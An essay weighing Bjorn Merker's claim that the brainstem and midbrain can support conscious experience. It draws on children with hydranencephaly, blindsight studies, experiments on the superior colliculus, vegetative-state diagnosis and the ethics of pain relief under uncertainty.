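Sam Doesburg and Lawrence Ward posed a dilemma using the box jellyfish, which hunts, mates and avoids obstacles but which Merker denies has any experience. They expected that it could also learn preferences, although they thought nobody had done most of the experiments. In 2023 Jan Bielecki and colleagues showed that one species learns from collisions to avoid obstacles. If a jellyfish can do these things unconsciously, a child without a cortex may be able to as well, but if such behavior does indicate experience, the jellyfish may have some too.

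The comparison with jellyfish isn't exact, because the children behave differently toward their families and no one has reported this in jellyfish. Merker instead distinguishes the two by saying that the children have the right neural arrangement and jellyfish lack it. That is consistent, but it means that behavior no longer separates the conscious cases from the unconscious ones.

### A conscious creature and a conscious state

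Philosophers distinguish between calling a creature conscious and calling one of its mental states conscious. Piccinini counts a person who is awake or dreaming as a conscious creature, but not a person in a coma. A mental state is conscious if it is an experience, such as a felt pain. A conscious creature can also have unconscious states, such as the processing that keeps someone balanced while they talk.

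Piccinini thinks Merker has offered a theory of what makes a creature conscious. It's uncontroversial that people need a brainstem to be conscious in this sense. Merker makes the stronger claim that a brainstem alone can keep a creature conscious, and the even stronger claim that experience can occur there. According to Piccinini, Merker's evidence does little to support this last claim beyond supporting the previous one. Merker would also need to show that a conscious creature always has experiences. Piccinini finds that hard to accept without qualification, partly because of blindsight, in which people respond to things they deny seeing.

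Merker groups Piccinini with Coenen and Morin and answers all three with the same clarification about wakefulness. This only partly answers Piccinini. A child who integrates her needs, targets and actions is doing much more than opening her eyes, but one can still ask whether any of it feels like something. Merker's better answer is that running his model of a body in a world is the same thing as having experience. Piccinini could accept everything Merker says about the children's brains and still reject that claim.

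In his later post, Piccinini proposed a test based on the children's sleep rather than their waking behavior. If their sleep has phases like REM sleep, when people often have vivid dreams, he would count that as evidence of experience. Lynne Trease, whose eight-year-old daughter Nikki had hydranencephaly, told him that Nikki's eyes often moved rapidly while she slept. Piccinini thought that, if Trease was right, the burden of proof would begin to shift to those who deny that the children have experiences. A reader, Nigel Pedersen, replied that the burden would stay with those who claim that they do.

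Pedersen is right to doubt the test. Around 1960 Jouvet found that cats whose brains he had cut just above the pons still had periods of rapid eye movement and limp muscles. The pons, which lies below Merker's core system, can evidently produce these signs by itself. Nikki's eye movements therefore suggest that her pons was working, but not that she was dreaming. Their absence would also have been weak evidence that she wasn't dreaming, since her illness could have damaged her pons or the nerves to her eyes.

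### How much the behavior depends on the theory

Merker concedes that behavior alone can't settle who is conscious. This makes it difficult for him to use the children as evidence, because he has to rely on his theory to identify the mechanism behind their behavior as a mechanism of consciousness.

Some made-up numbers can illustrate how strongly the children's behavior supports the idea that the upper brainstem can support experience. Suppose that, before hearing about the children, someone gives a 20 percent chance that the upper brainstem can support experience, a 40 percent chance that it can organize rich behavior without experience, and a 40 percent chance that it can do neither. Suppose also that the children's behavior has an 80 percent chance of occurring if the brainstem can organize it, with or without experience, and a 10 percent chance if it can't.

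After learning about the behavior, this person should raise the probability of experience from 20 to about 31 percent, so the behavior supports Merker. But the probability of organized, unfelt behavior also rises, from 40 to about 62 percent, and remains twice as high as that of experience. The behavior is evidence against the view that the brainstem can manage only reflexes. It doesn't help us decide between Merker and Behrendt, because they both expected it.

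This doesn't make Merker's reasoning circular, because he has separate grounds for the theory and for the claim about the children. He bases the theory on the structure of ordinary human experience, and the claim about the children on the signs of awareness that doctors accept from other patients.

Merker's argument is better understood as an inference to the best explanation, in which one accepts a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. He can use one mechanism to explain why human experience has the structure it does, why animals without a cortex still act coherently, and why the children seem pleased or upset. That breadth gives his hypothesis some support. The argument's weak point is that Behrendt can use the same mechanism to explain the coherent action and apparent emotion while saying that experience requires the cortex.

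The medical argument has a similar weakness. Doctors trust signs such as tracking an object partly because, in people with a damaged but working cortex, these signs go along with other evidence of awareness, including speech. Children without a cortex can't confirm the signs by describing their experience. The signs may still indicate awareness in these children, but Merker has to extrapolate from people with very different brains.

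Researchers could strengthen the inference with tasks that people can do only when they consciously perceive something. In 1998 Robert Clark and Larry Squire reported a possible example. They played a tone to volunteers and, after a short silence, blew a puff of air at their eyes. The volunteers learned to blink in time only if they had noticed that the tone predicted the puff. When the tone continued until the puff, they could learn without noticing. Researchers still disagree about how strictly this difference holds.

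If a child without a cortex learned across the silence, it would be somewhat harder to say that she was unaware of the tone, though Behrendt could still say that a brainstem learns the task in a different, unconscious way. If she failed, the result would be ambiguous, because the task also requires memory that the hippocampus normally supports. Success on several such tasks would make Behrendt's position less plausible, though no single task would rule it out.

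### The corticocentric reading faces the same test

Most evidence that experience depends on the cortex comes from people who can report what they experience. Since speech also depends on the cortex, the silence of someone without a cortex can't show that they experience nothing.

Defenders of the corticocentric view also need a theory to infer experience from brain activity. They usually point out that certain cortical activity accompanies the experiences people report. This is good evidence about which activity goes with experience in those people, but it doesn't rule out that a brain that never had a working cortex could produce experience in another way.

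Researchers can match changes in cortical activity to changes in what people say they see, but they can't do this for a midbrain working alone. The view that consciousness depends on the cortex is therefore better supported than Merker's as an account of adult human experience, though its advantage is much smaller for children missing most of their cortex.

The psychologist Carroll Izard argued in his commentary that young infants, whose cortex is still immature, probably rely on the same brainstem system as children with hydranencephaly, and that the two groups should show similar emotions. At three or four months, healthy babies can tell their mothers' emotional expressions apart, and they often try to regain their mother's attention when she suddenly keeps her face still. Most people would find it absurd to say that such a baby feels nothing.

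This comparison makes it harder to dismiss the children's emotions on the grounds that they can't talk or reflect. But a baby's cortex, though immature, is active. K. J. S. Anand, a pediatrician who studies pain, cites recordings in which even premature newborns had specific cortical responses to touch and painful stimuli. A theorist who thinks consciousness depends on the cortex can therefore say that the baby feels something and the child without a cortex doesn't. This position is coherent, but the evidence for it has to come from the theory, since the two may behave in much the same way.

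### Diagnosing the vegetative state

Doctors diagnose a vegetative state mostly by the absence of signs of awareness. Under the 1994 guidance from the Multi-Society Task Force, patients have sleep-wake cycles but show no evidence of being aware of themselves or their surroundings. They make no sustained, repeatable, purposeful or voluntary response to sights, sounds, touch or painful stimuli, and show no sign of understanding or using language. They may still grimace, cry or smile for no apparent reason.

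Merker objects to routinely diagnosing children with hydranencephaly as vegetative, because a doctor who does so from a scan is assuming that consciousness requires a cortex instead of examining how the child responds.

An examination could well find that some children who lack most of their cortex are minimally conscious. In 2002 Joseph Giacino and colleagues defined the minimally conscious state, in which a patient shows limited but definite evidence of awareness. Behavior that can count as evidence includes following a moving object with the eyes, and smiling or crying at emotional events but not at neutral ones. The children whom Shewmon described seem to meet this standard, and so would many of the children in Aleman and Merker's survey if their caregivers' reports were accurate.

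Responsive behavior in children without a cerebral cortex is a good reason to stop calling them vegetative, even for someone who rejects Merker's theory, but it is a weaker reason to conclude that they are conscious. The term "minimally conscious" assumes that such behavior shows experience, which is the point in dispute. Some neurologists now prefer "unresponsive wakefulness syndrome" to "vegetative state" because it describes only what they observe. A similarly neutral term for patients who do respond would let doctors record a child's abilities without first deciding whether the child is conscious.

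### Hidden awareness

Some patients are aware even though careful examiners see no sign of it. In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned a 23-year-old woman who met the criteria for a vegetative state five months after a traffic accident. They asked her to imagine playing tennis and, at other times, walking through her home. Each request produced activity in the same cortical areas as in healthy volunteers.

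Yelena Bodien and colleagues published a much larger study in 2024. Of 241 patients who gave no visible response to commands, 60 (about a quarter) followed instructions of this kind, according to brain scans or EEG. The test also missed many people, as only 43 of 112 patients who could follow commands at the bedside passed it.

These findings show that a lack of responses doesn't prove a lack of awareness. But they don't directly support Merker's strong claim, because every patient who passed had enough working cortex to understand an instruction and carry it out mentally. A child with hydranencephaly would probably fail even if she had rich experiences, since most of these children don't seem to understand language and have lost much of the cortex that the test measures.

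The children respond visibly but have little or no cortical activity, which is nearly the reverse of Owen's patient, who had organized cortical activity but no visible response. Doctors who accept one kind of evidence without the other should explain why. One reason they have is that following an instruction for half a minute is close to giving a report, while smiling is not.

### Do these children show that the mind isn't physical?

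In *What Do People Who Are Conscious But Lack a Cortex Demonstrate?*, O'Leary interviews the neurosurgeon Michael Egnor, with whom she wrote a book defending the existence of the soul. Egnor describes a patient called Charlie, who had hydranencephaly and lived to age seven. He says Charlie showed joy, sadness, fear and affection. Egnor argues that a single conscious person without a cortex would disprove virtually every materialist theory of consciousness. He and O'Leary think that abstract thought, reason and free will don't originate in the physical world.

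Egnor is right that if Charlie was conscious without a working cortex, any theory that requires one is false. But Charlie had a brainstem. Egnor himself makes an exception for Mark Solms, who places the source of consciousness in the brainstem's reticular activating system, and Merker's theory survives for the same reason. At most, Charlie's case could show that many theories place consciousness in the wrong part of the brain.

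Egnor would have evidence against all brain theories only if he found someone who was conscious without any brain activity that could explain it. A tiny injury to the brainstem can leave a person in a coma, which suggests that he won't find such a person.

The children's abilities also fit poorly with Egnor's view of abstract thought. If reasoning comes from something nonphysical and emotion from the brain, one might expect losing the cortex to damage the children's emotions more than their reasoning. Yet they seem to have emotions and show little or no sign of abstract thought. If Egnor replied that the soul needs a cortex to express its thoughts, his theory would predict the same disabilities as a theory on which the cortex does the thinking, so the disabilities couldn't support it.

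O'Leary also quotes an article in which the neurologist Steven Novella says that no one without a cortex is conscious. According to the article, Novella and another scientist also stressed the brain's ability to reorganize when cortex is missing. Reorganization explains well how people cope without part of their cortex, but in a child with no working cortex, it would have to happen in the tissue below. That tissue could come to support experience, which would make Novella wrong, so he needs a separate argument that the child's behavior happens without experience.

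### Pain relief

Doctors have to decide whether to treat a patient for pain before this dispute is settled. In his commentary on Merker, Anand reviews evidence that patients with impaired cortical function are more often in pain than other patients and receive fewer painkillers. Older people with dementia get fewer and lower doses of painkillers than comparable people without it. Doctors also used to operate on newborns without adequate anesthesia because they thought newborns were insensitive to pain.

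Anand partly blames the profession's definition of pain. The standard definition at the time came with a note that people learn to use the word through injuries early in life, and it encouraged doctors to treat a verbal report as the gold standard. Some then argued that a baby had to learn what pain was before feeling it. Anand points out that the baby would also have to feel pain to learn what it was. In 2020 the International Association for the Study of Pain revised its notes to say that being unable to communicate doesn't rule out pain.

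Anand also argues that damage to the part of the cortex that handles touch doesn't change pain in adults, while damage to the thalamus does. The pain researcher Marshall Devor adds that surgeons almost never cause pain by stimulating the surface of the cortex, and that even massive cortical injuries don't abolish pain. These findings make subcortical pain more plausible, but they don't establish that these children feel pain, because the adults still had other cortex and the thalamus may not work normally in a child without a cortex. Devor himself says that wincing or pulling away proves only that the nervous system has registered the stimulus.

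Treating the child for pain can be justified without proof that the child feels it. If untreated pain would be 20 times as bad as the side effects of treatment, treatment is worthwhile whenever the chance that the child feels pain is above 5 percent. Side effects can be serious because some painkillers slow breathing and many of these children have lung problems. A doctor might therefore use a numbing cream readily and a strong opioid more carefully. Pain relief can also have benefits that don't depend on whether the child feels pain. In 1987 Anand and his colleagues found that premature babies who received the opioid fentanyl during heart surgery had smaller stress responses and fewer complications than babies who didn't.

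Regulators have already had to make a decision of this kind about animals. *Animal welfare aspects in respect of the slaughter or killing* (More, Bicout and colleagues, 2017) advised the European Union on what to do with the fetuses of livestock in the last third of pregnancy. The countries that requested the advice had cited Merker's view that conscious perception also takes place in the brainstem.

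| What the panel considered | Its estimate |
|---|---|
| The fetus has the anatomy and physiology needed for pain or discomfort | 90–100 percent |
| The state of its brain allows conscious perception based in the cortex | 1–33 percent |
| The state of its brain allows conscious perception below the cortex, if such a thing exists | 1–33 percent |

More and colleagues then gave advice for both possibilities. If fetuses can't suffer, slaughterhouse workers should leave them undisturbed in the womb for 30 minutes after the mother dies. If they might, and someone discovers the pregnancy when the mother arrives, workers should kill the mother and fetus together with an overdose of anesthetic. The low estimates reflect conditions in the womb, such as low oxygen and chemicals that suppress brain activity, so they don't apply to a child who is awake. The method is still useful because the panel didn't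 treat unlikely suffering as impossible.

### Moral standing under uncertainty

Pain relief is a relatively easy case because a mistake in one direction usually does little harm. It's harder to decide what else people owe these children. In *Congenitally decorticate children's potential and rights*, Andersson (2020) connects their rights to their potential as well as to the abilities they already have. This matters because of the self-fulfilling prophecy that Shewmon's team described. If a child could learn to use a switch or communicate a preference, but only with help, it would be unfair to judge her by what she does without help. A right to support for her potential would include glasses, therapy and time to play, as well as protection from pain.

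A child's potential is also uncertain. She may never develop the abilities people hope for, so her claim to decent care should not depend entirely on it. Her claim does not have to depend on whether Merker is right either, since many people think a child has rights simply as a human being or as a member of a family. If she has experiences, things can also go well or badly from her own point of view.

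The philosopher Jonathan Birch offers a way to make such decisions in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). By "sentience" he means the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. He calls a being a "sentience candidate" if the evidence leaves a realistic possibility of sentience that would be irresponsible to ignore, and if people know enough to design precautions. He thinks reasonable people can disagree about theories that place sentience in the midbrain. Merker's theory therefore doesn't have to be probably true to affect how doctors behave.

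Almost anything might be sentient in some remote sense, so a precautionary rule could demand too much. Birch tries to prevent this by requiring realistic evidence and asking that precautions be proportionate to the risk. He wants panels of ordinary citizens, advised by experts, to judge what is proportionate, because the decision involves values as well as science. This seems reasonable, although families who live with the condition would need a strong voice on any panel considering these children.

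Birch recommends that doctors planning everyday care for patients with disorders of consciousness assume that the patients can feel. He doesn't think this assumption settles whether to prolong a patient's life. If a child can feel, a longer life may bring her more pleasure from music and familiar voices, or more pain from seizures and surgery. Her doctors and parents would have to judge which is more likely from her smiles and cries, even though it is disputed whether these show feeling.

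## Evidence on the midbrain when the cortex is present

Unlike children without a cortex, adults with most of their cortex can describe what they experience, so studying them is a better way to test Merker's weaker claim, that the midbrain helps constitute ordinary experience. Some of these adults can also help test his strong claim. A person who has lost the primary visual cortex still has a midbrain that receives signals from the eyes, so researchers can ask whether that person sees anything.

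Most of this research concerns vision and the superior colliculus. The colliculus is only one part of Merker's system, so a negative result about it would not settle whether the periaqueductal gray or the hypothalamus contributes feelings.

### The Sprague effect

Each half of the brain deals mainly with the opposite half of the visual scene. In 1966 the neuroscientist James Sprague removed the visual areas at the back of one hemisphere in cats. A cat that lost the left visual areas stopped responding to anything on its right and seemed permanently blind there. Sprague then removed the colliculus on the intact right side, and the cat began to turn toward things on its right again.

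| Damage | Response to things on the cat's right |
|---|---|
| None | Turns toward them and can distinguish patterns |
| Left visual cortex | None |
| Left visual cortex and right colliculus | Turns toward moving things and approaches them, but can't distinguish patterns |
| Left visual cortex and the middle of the bridge of fibers between the colliculi | The same |

The second injury helps because the first one also disrupts the midbrain. The left colliculus, which turns the cat to the right, survives the first operation but loses the strong input it normally gets from the left visual cortex. It still receives inhibition, some of it from the right substantia nigra, whose fibers cross the midline through the bridge between the colliculi. With less excitation and the same inhibition, the left colliculus stops triggering movements. Cutting the bridge removes some of the inhibition. Removing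 the right colliculus probably works for the same reason, since it also destroys the crossing fibers. In 1990 Wallace, Rosenquist and Sprague supported this explanation when they restored orienting by damaging the substantia nigra itself, although other pathways may also contribute.

With permanent damage, the brain might have rewired itself between operations. Stephen Lomber and Bertram Payne avoided this problem in 1996 by cooling brain tissue, which silences it only while it is cold. When they cooled the region where the occipital, parietal and temporal lobes meet on one side of the brain, cats ignored the opposite half of space. The cats responded again when the researchers also cooled either the colliculus or the matching area of cortex on the other side. Silencing more of the brain restored the cats' responses, so they had evidently ignored half of space because the two sides of the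 brain were out of balance.

Merker concludes that researchers who ignore such remote effects will credit the cortex with too much. He is right, and this helps to defend his strong claim against the objection that monkeys without a cortex perform poorly. But the Sprague effect doesn't show that the midbrain alone is enough for seeing. Sprague's cats still had one whole hemisphere and part of the other, and an unconscious mechanism could turn a cat's head toward something that moves. The cats also failed with patterns, which suggests that the cortex does something for vision that the midbrain can't take over.

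### Monkeys without a colliculus

Key and colleagues argue that the effects of removing the colliculus refute Merker. If the colliculus were necessary for visual consciousness, an animal without one should be blind, yet rodents and primates that lose it have only modest problems. People who lose the primary visual cortex do go blind, and people with damage to certain areas further along the visual pathway can lose their experience of color.

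Merker had predicted that damage to the colliculus would have a modest effect. He compares the colliculus to the commander of a well-organized army, which can keep fighting without him. Macaques with collicular damage can still look at targets, but they make a smaller variety of eye movements and are unusually hard to distract. The frontal eye fields, an area of cortex that helps to control gaze, also serve as a backup. Peter Schiller and colleagues found around 1980 that monkeys could still look at targets after losing either the colliculus or the frontal eye fields, but had severe and lasting trouble after losing both.

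Key and colleagues' comparison is also uneven. People with damage to the visual cortex say that they can't see, while monkeys without a colliculus only behave as if they can. Key and colleagues argue elsewhere in the paper that behavior is a poor guide to an animal's experience, so they shouldn't rely on it here. Still, anyone who treats an animal's behavior as evidence of consciousness, as Merker often does, should accept that these monkeys probably see. That rules out a version of the weaker claim on which nobody can see without a colliculus, but it doesn't affect the strong claim, which is about what the midbrain can do without a cortex.

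Silencing part of the colliculus for an hour or so shows more about its role than removing it, because the rest of the brain has less time to compensate. In 2004 Robert McPeek and Edward Keller did this in monkeys that had to look at the odd one out in a display. When the target was in the affected part of the visual field, the monkeys often looked at another item instead. In 2010 Lee Lovejoy and Richard Krauzlis found a similar problem in monkeys that had to keep their eyes still and judge which way the dots in one patch were moving while ignoring another patch. With the relevant part of the colliculus silenced, the monkeys tended to base their answer on the wrong patch. They had much less trouble without a competing patch.

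These results fit the idea that the colliculus helps select among rival contents. But a monkey that gives the wrong answer may have seen both patches normally and used the wrong one. Alexandre Zénon and Krauzlis made this possibility more plausible in 2012, when they silenced the colliculus while recording from areas of cortex that respond to motion. The monkeys became much worse at noticing changes in the patch they were supposed to watch, yet cells in those areas still responded more strongly to that patch, as they normally do when a monkey attends to it. So the colliculus affects what a monkey does with visual information by some route other than boosting these cortical responses. Nobody knows whether that route changes what the monkey sees or only what it decides.

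### Stimulating the colliculus

Merker puts more weight on an experiment that James Cavanaugh and Robert Wurtz published in 2004. It used change blindness, the failure to notice a large change in a scene when something interrupts the view. Monkeys watched patches of moving dots. The screen went blank for a moment, and when the dots returned, those in one patch sometimes moved in a new direction. The monkeys often missed the change, but they did better if a visual cue had drawn their attention to the right place beforehand.

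Cavanaugh and Wurtz then replaced the cue with a weak current in the part of the colliculus that corresponded to that place. The monkeys again noticed more changes and reacted faster. In 2005 James Müller and colleagues found that stimulating the colliculus with a current too weak to move the eyes could also help monkeys judge the direction of motion.

Merker treats change blindness as a deletion from consciousness that collicular stimulation can reverse. If he is right, the experiment supports the weaker claim, since activity in the midbrain would affect whether a monkey experiences a change. But it supports only an influence on experience, because the colliculus may direct attention while the cortex produces what the monkey sees.

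The human colliculus probably does similar work. *Spatial evolution in temporal dynamics of hemodynamic response function*, a study using an unusually powerful MRI scanner, lists target selection, visual attention and decision making among its functions. In *Attention selectively enhances collision sensitivity in the superficial SC*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed people objects that seemed to be approaching, some on course to hit the bridge of the nose and others to narrowly miss. In the upper half of the visual field, the surface layers of the colliculus responded more to a hit than to a near miss, and attention increased this sensitivity. So the human colliculus registers something that matters urgently to the viewer, as Merker's theory would suggest, but an alarm system that worked without any feeling would need to register it too.

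### Blindsight

If the midbrain produced visual experience, one might expect people who have lost the primary visual cortex to keep some of that experience. Most such patients say they see nothing in the affected part of the visual field. In 1974 Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues described a patient, DB, whose surgeon had removed much of the primary visual cortex on the right. DB could point quite accurately to lights on his left, but said he was only guessing. Weiskrantz called this blindsight.

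Experiments on monkeys suggest that the colliculus guides some of these responses. In 1977 Charles Mohler and Wurtz removed part of the primary visual cortex from monkeys. With practice, the monkeys learned to look at lights in the affected part of their visual field again, but they lost this ability when the experimenters also damaged the matching part of the colliculus. Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig then asked whether such monkeys see the lights. In their 1995 experiment, monkeys that had lost the primary visual cortex on one side could touch lights on the affected side of their visual field. But when the monkeys could also signal that no light had appeared, they usually did so for lights they could easily have touched.

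These cases are a problem for the strong claim because a working colliculus apparently receives information about a light and guides a response to it without the person or monkey seeing the light. The problem would be smaller if other pathways were responsible for the response. In 2010 Michael Schmid and colleagues silenced the lateral geniculate nucleus, the thalamus's main relay for vision, in monkeys missing part of the primary visual cortex. The monkeys could no longer detect things in the affected part of their visual field. Some fibers from this nucleus go directly to other visual areas of the cortex, so blindsight may depend on cortex too. If so, blindsight is weaker evidence about what a midbrain can do alone, whether or not the patient sees anything.

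Merker's main reply concerns GY, a man who lost most of his left primary visual cortex in a traffic accident at age eight. GY took part in a large share of all blindsight research. For years he said he was aware of "something" when an object moved on his right, but that it wasn't like seeing. In 2001 Stoerig and Erhardt Barth showed him a moving bar on his blind side and tried to find an image for his good side that would look the same to him. He rejected blurred and faded versions of the bar but accepted a faint moving texture. He also judged the direction and orientation of the two about equally well. They never found a match for a bar that flashed without moving.

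Merker infers that GY had visual experiences on his blind side all along. GY may have denied seeing because he took "seeing" to mean seeing an object, and the faint texture was nothing like an object. This is a good reason to be careful with verbal reports, and makes it likely that some visual experience can survive the loss of the primary visual cortex. Merker adds that the texture resembles what he thinks a midbrain could produce alone, and suggests that activity in GY's colliculus might be the experience itself. He admits there are other possibilities.

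One possibility is that GY's remaining cortex produced the experience. He had lost only a small part of his visual cortex, and the area that specializes in motion still responded when something moved on his blind side. That would also explain why Stoerig and Barth could match a moving bar but not a flashing one. Arash Sahraie and colleagues scanned GY in 1997 while he judged the movement of a spot on his blind side. He reported being aware of the spot only under some conditions, but he judged its movement about equally well in all of them. His colliculus was active when he reported no awareness. When he reported awareness, activity shifted to visual areas outside the primary visual cortex and to part of the frontal cortex. If the colliculus were producing his experience, one would expect the opposite pattern.

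Merker could answer that GY's reports of no awareness were unreliable as well. He has also suggested that people overlook the midbrain's crude picture because the cortex provides a much richer one. But the cortical picture contained little on GY's blind side, so the midbrain's picture should have been easiest to notice there. Merker might reply that GY's speech areas had no access to the midbrain's picture. In that case, reports from people with blindsight can neither refute nor support the strong claim.

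### Is blindsight just poor vision?

Later researchers have questioned whether patients with blindsight are ever completely unaware of what they respond to. In 2008 Morten Overgaard and colleagues tested a patient who seemed to have blindsight when she could report only whether she had seen something. They then had her rate her experience on a four-point scale from none to clear. Her answers became more accurate as her ratings rose, and there was little sign that she could respond correctly to things she hadn't experienced at all. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* describes this kind of scale as a more appropriate measure of perceptual consciousness than a yes-or-no answer.

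In 2021 the philosopher Ian Phillips argued that blindsight is degraded conscious vision that patients are reluctant to call seeing. A simple model shows how reluctance could produce the usual results. Suppose a signal in the brain averages 1 when a faint light appears and 0 when there is no light, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A cautious patient who says "yes" only when the signal is above 2 will report about 16 percent of the lights, and will report a light about 2 percent of the time when there is none. But if the light appears in one of two intervals and she has to choose between them, she can pick the one with the stronger signal and be right about 76 percent of the time. She would seem to be guessing well about lights she mostly denies seeing, although her experience is the same in both tests.

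Caution doesn't fully explain the difference between GY's results in the two kinds of test. In 1997 Paul Azzopardi and Cowey measured how well he could detect a stimulus in both, using a method that corrects for caution. He was still more sensitive when choosing between two intervals than when saying yes or no, and healthy people looking at very faint stimuli didn't show this difference. Matthias Michel and Hakwan Lau have defended the possibility of unconscious blindsight against Phillips, so the dispute is still open.

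If blindsight is poor conscious vision, Merker can reject the main evidence that activity in the superior colliculus occurs without experience. That would answer one objection to his strong claim, but it wouldn't support the claim. For that, he would need a patient whose remaining vision clearly didn't depend on the remaining cortex.

Some people who have lost an entire hemisphere can still respond to things on their blind side, even though the visual cortex that would normally process them is gone. In 2006, Sandra Leh and colleagues studied patients missing a hemisphere, using a form of MRI that traces nerve fibers. Those with blindsight had connections between the colliculus on the damaged side and the cortex of the remaining hemisphere, while those without blindsight did not seem to. So even in these patients, the midbrain may depend on cortex on the other side.

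### Is the colliculus necessary or sufficient?

In 2006 Susanne Watkins and colleagues scanned people during an illusion in which a single flash, accompanied by two quick beeps, sometimes looks like two flashes. Activity in the colliculus differed according to whether people saw one flash or two, even though the flash and beeps were the same each time. Merker cites this as evidence of a link between the midbrain and the contents of consciousness, which would support his weaker claim.

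But early visual cortex showed similar changes. The colliculus might have influenced the cortex, or the cortex might have influenced the colliculus, to which it sends many fibers. In their commentary on Merker, Watkins and Rees describe their finding as a correlation and argue that the human colliculus may be neither sufficient nor necessary for consciousness.

They argue against sufficiency from blindsight. In GY, the colliculus responded to moving objects on his blind side and even to the emotions on faces that he said he couldn't see. This shows at most that collicular activity isn't enough for an experience that a person can report. Merker's strong claim is about a whole system in which the colliculus interacts with needs and actions, so he could also say that a response in the colliculus need not engage the whole system. He would then have to explain why the faces and moving objects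 didn't engage it.

Watkins and Rees give three reasons to doubt that the colliculus is necessary. People can see stimuli that affect only the short-wavelength cones, the cells in the eye most sensitive to blue light, although these cones send no direct signals to the colliculus. Electrical stimulation of the visual cortex can make people see something without any signal from the eye. And a patient whose colliculi were damaged on both sides was still aware of what he saw.

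Merker has a good answer to the first two. Visual cortex sends signals directly to the colliculus, so the colliculus could take part in an experience that began with blue light or with an electrode. In 2014 Nathan Hall and Carol Colby supported this answer when they found cells in the monkey colliculus that respond to stimuli designed to affect only the short-wavelength cones. But the answer doesn't show that anyone needed the colliculus to see the light.

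### The patient who made Merker revise a prediction

The patient with the damaged colliculi, whom Rodger Weddell described in 2004, was harder to explain. He had a tumor in the roof of the midbrain, and surgeons had damaged his frontal cortex while inserting an emergency shunt. He neglected the left side of space at some stages of his illness and the right side at others. Weddell thought that the frontal damage had caused neglect and that the growing tumor later relieved it, much as a second injury had helped Sprague's cats. Merker calls Weddell's reasoning impressive but says it depends on many assumptions. The tumor also invaded the thalamus, and nobody knew exactly how much of the colliculi it had destroyed at each stage.

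Merker had predicted that one conscious content would never replace another without the help of the midbrain and diencephalon. But the patient could still do perimetry, a test in which someone looks straight ahead and reports small lights that appear elsewhere. When someone notices a new light, one conscious content replaces another. If the tumor had cut the colliculi off from the thalamus and cortex, the patient was noticing the lights without help from the colliculi. Merker conceded that Watkins and Rees were right and that his prediction needed revision.

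He suggested that the colliculus may be necessary only when stimuli compete. Perimetry usually presents one light at a time, so there is little competition, whereas neglect often worsens when something appears on both sides at once. The revised prediction fits the monkeys that could judge one patch of dots but had trouble with two. It also makes the weaker claim more modest, because if a person can become aware of a single light without the colliculus, the colliculus isn't necessary for every visual experience. It may only help determine which of several possible experiences a person has.

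Researchers could test this in other patients with damage to both colliculi by showing them one light or two and asking them to rate how clearly they saw each. Merker should expect them to see single lights normally and to miss one of a pair more often than other people do. Such patients are rare, and their tumors or strokes usually damage neighboring tissue too. Even one patient with a small, well-mapped injury would help, because monkeys can't say whether a patch they failed to choose looked any different.

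### Stimulating the human midbrain

The midbrain's main contribution to experience may lie outside vision. Stimulating the periaqueductal gray in awake people causes powerful emotional reactions. Coppola describes a woman who became severely depressed when doctors stimulated her left substantia nigra. Boulos-Paul Bejjani and colleagues reported the case in 1999. The woman had Parkinson's disease and no history of depression. During the stimulation she began to cry and said she no longer wanted to live, and she recovered within about a minute and a half after the current stopped.

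Coppola contrasts cases like this with a review of 1,537 stimulations of the cortex in 67 patients. Stimulating areas for a single sense often changed what patients experienced, but stimulating the prefrontal cortex or the inner surface of the cortex toward the back rarely did. He concludes that stimulation below the cortex produces the most extreme changes and that this points to a primary role for older parts of the brain.

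The extreme cases make it hard to regard the midbrain as only an on-off switch, because the woman was awake throughout and the content of her experience changed. This supports the weaker claim more directly than most of the work on vision. But her midbrain was connected to a working cortex, and a scan showed that cortical activity changed too, so changes in the cortex may have caused her despair. A small electrode can also have large effects wherever many fibers run close together. Some of Coppola's other examples, such as intense pleasure from stimulating the nucleus accumbens, involve the basal ganglia, which are below the cortex but outside Merker's core system.

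### Recording below the human cortex

Surgeons who implant electrodes to treat epilepsy or tremor can record from deep brain structures while patients are awake. Researchers usually present a stimulus so faint that the patient notices it about half the time, then compare the trials in which the patient noticed it with those in which the patient didn't.

Pereira, Faivre and colleagues (2025) did this during 36 operations, reported in *Subcortical correlates of consciousness with human single neuron recordings*. They applied weak vibrations to the patient's palm while recording from the thalamus or from the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure just under the zona incerta. The patient had to wait for a signal before saying whether there had been a vibration, so preparing to speak couldn't easily explain the results. Of the 35 cells with good enough data, eight (23 percent) fired differently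 when the patient felt the vibration. The difference began an average of about 160 milliseconds after the vibration.

Six of the eight cells fired more when the patient missed the vibration. Since the subthalamic nucleus tends to inhibit the cortex, Pereira and colleagues suggest that it raises the amount of evidence the brain needs before a sensation becomes conscious. They think it may help control access to consciousness without representing what the person feels. That would resemble the role Merker gives the zona incerta in a brain with a cortex, though the subthalamic nucleus works mainly as part of the basal ganglia.

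The evidence from the thalamus is more extensive. According to *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, one group recorded an electrical response there about a quarter of a second after patients saw a faint face, but not when they missed it. In another study, published in *Science* in 2025, five patients looked at faint striped patterns. Activity in the thalamus differed between seen and unseen patterns as early as 200 milliseconds after they appeared. The difference was earliest and strongest in the medial and intralaminar nuclei, near the middle of the thalamus, and information seemed to flow more from these nuclei to the prefrontal cortex than the other way.

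Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural mechanism of conscious perception for potential clinical applications*, call these nuclei the true "gatekeepers" of conscious perception and say that the study overturned the view of the thalamus as a mere relay. Several of them had worked on the study. Five patients with a brain disorder are too few for such a strong conclusion, and many theories that place experience in the cortex already gave the thalamus an active role. Like the evidence from absence seizures, the finding fits Penfield and Jasper's centrencephalic system, which included the intralaminar nuclei, better than it fits a theory centered on the midbrain.

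As Paul and colleagues warn, activity that differs between conscious and unconscious trials may be only a prerequisite or a consequence of the experience. Activity that comes early and leads activity in the prefrontal cortex is unlikely to be merely a consequence of deciding what to report, but it could easily be a prerequisite. Alertness could also explain the difference, since people notice more when they are alert. *Brain-wide arousal signals are segregated from movement planning in the superior colliculus* (Johnston and Smith, 2025) reports that the activity of some cells in the monkey colliculus drifts over tens of minutes. Anyone who records from the human colliculus will have to separate such drifts from changes in what a person sees.

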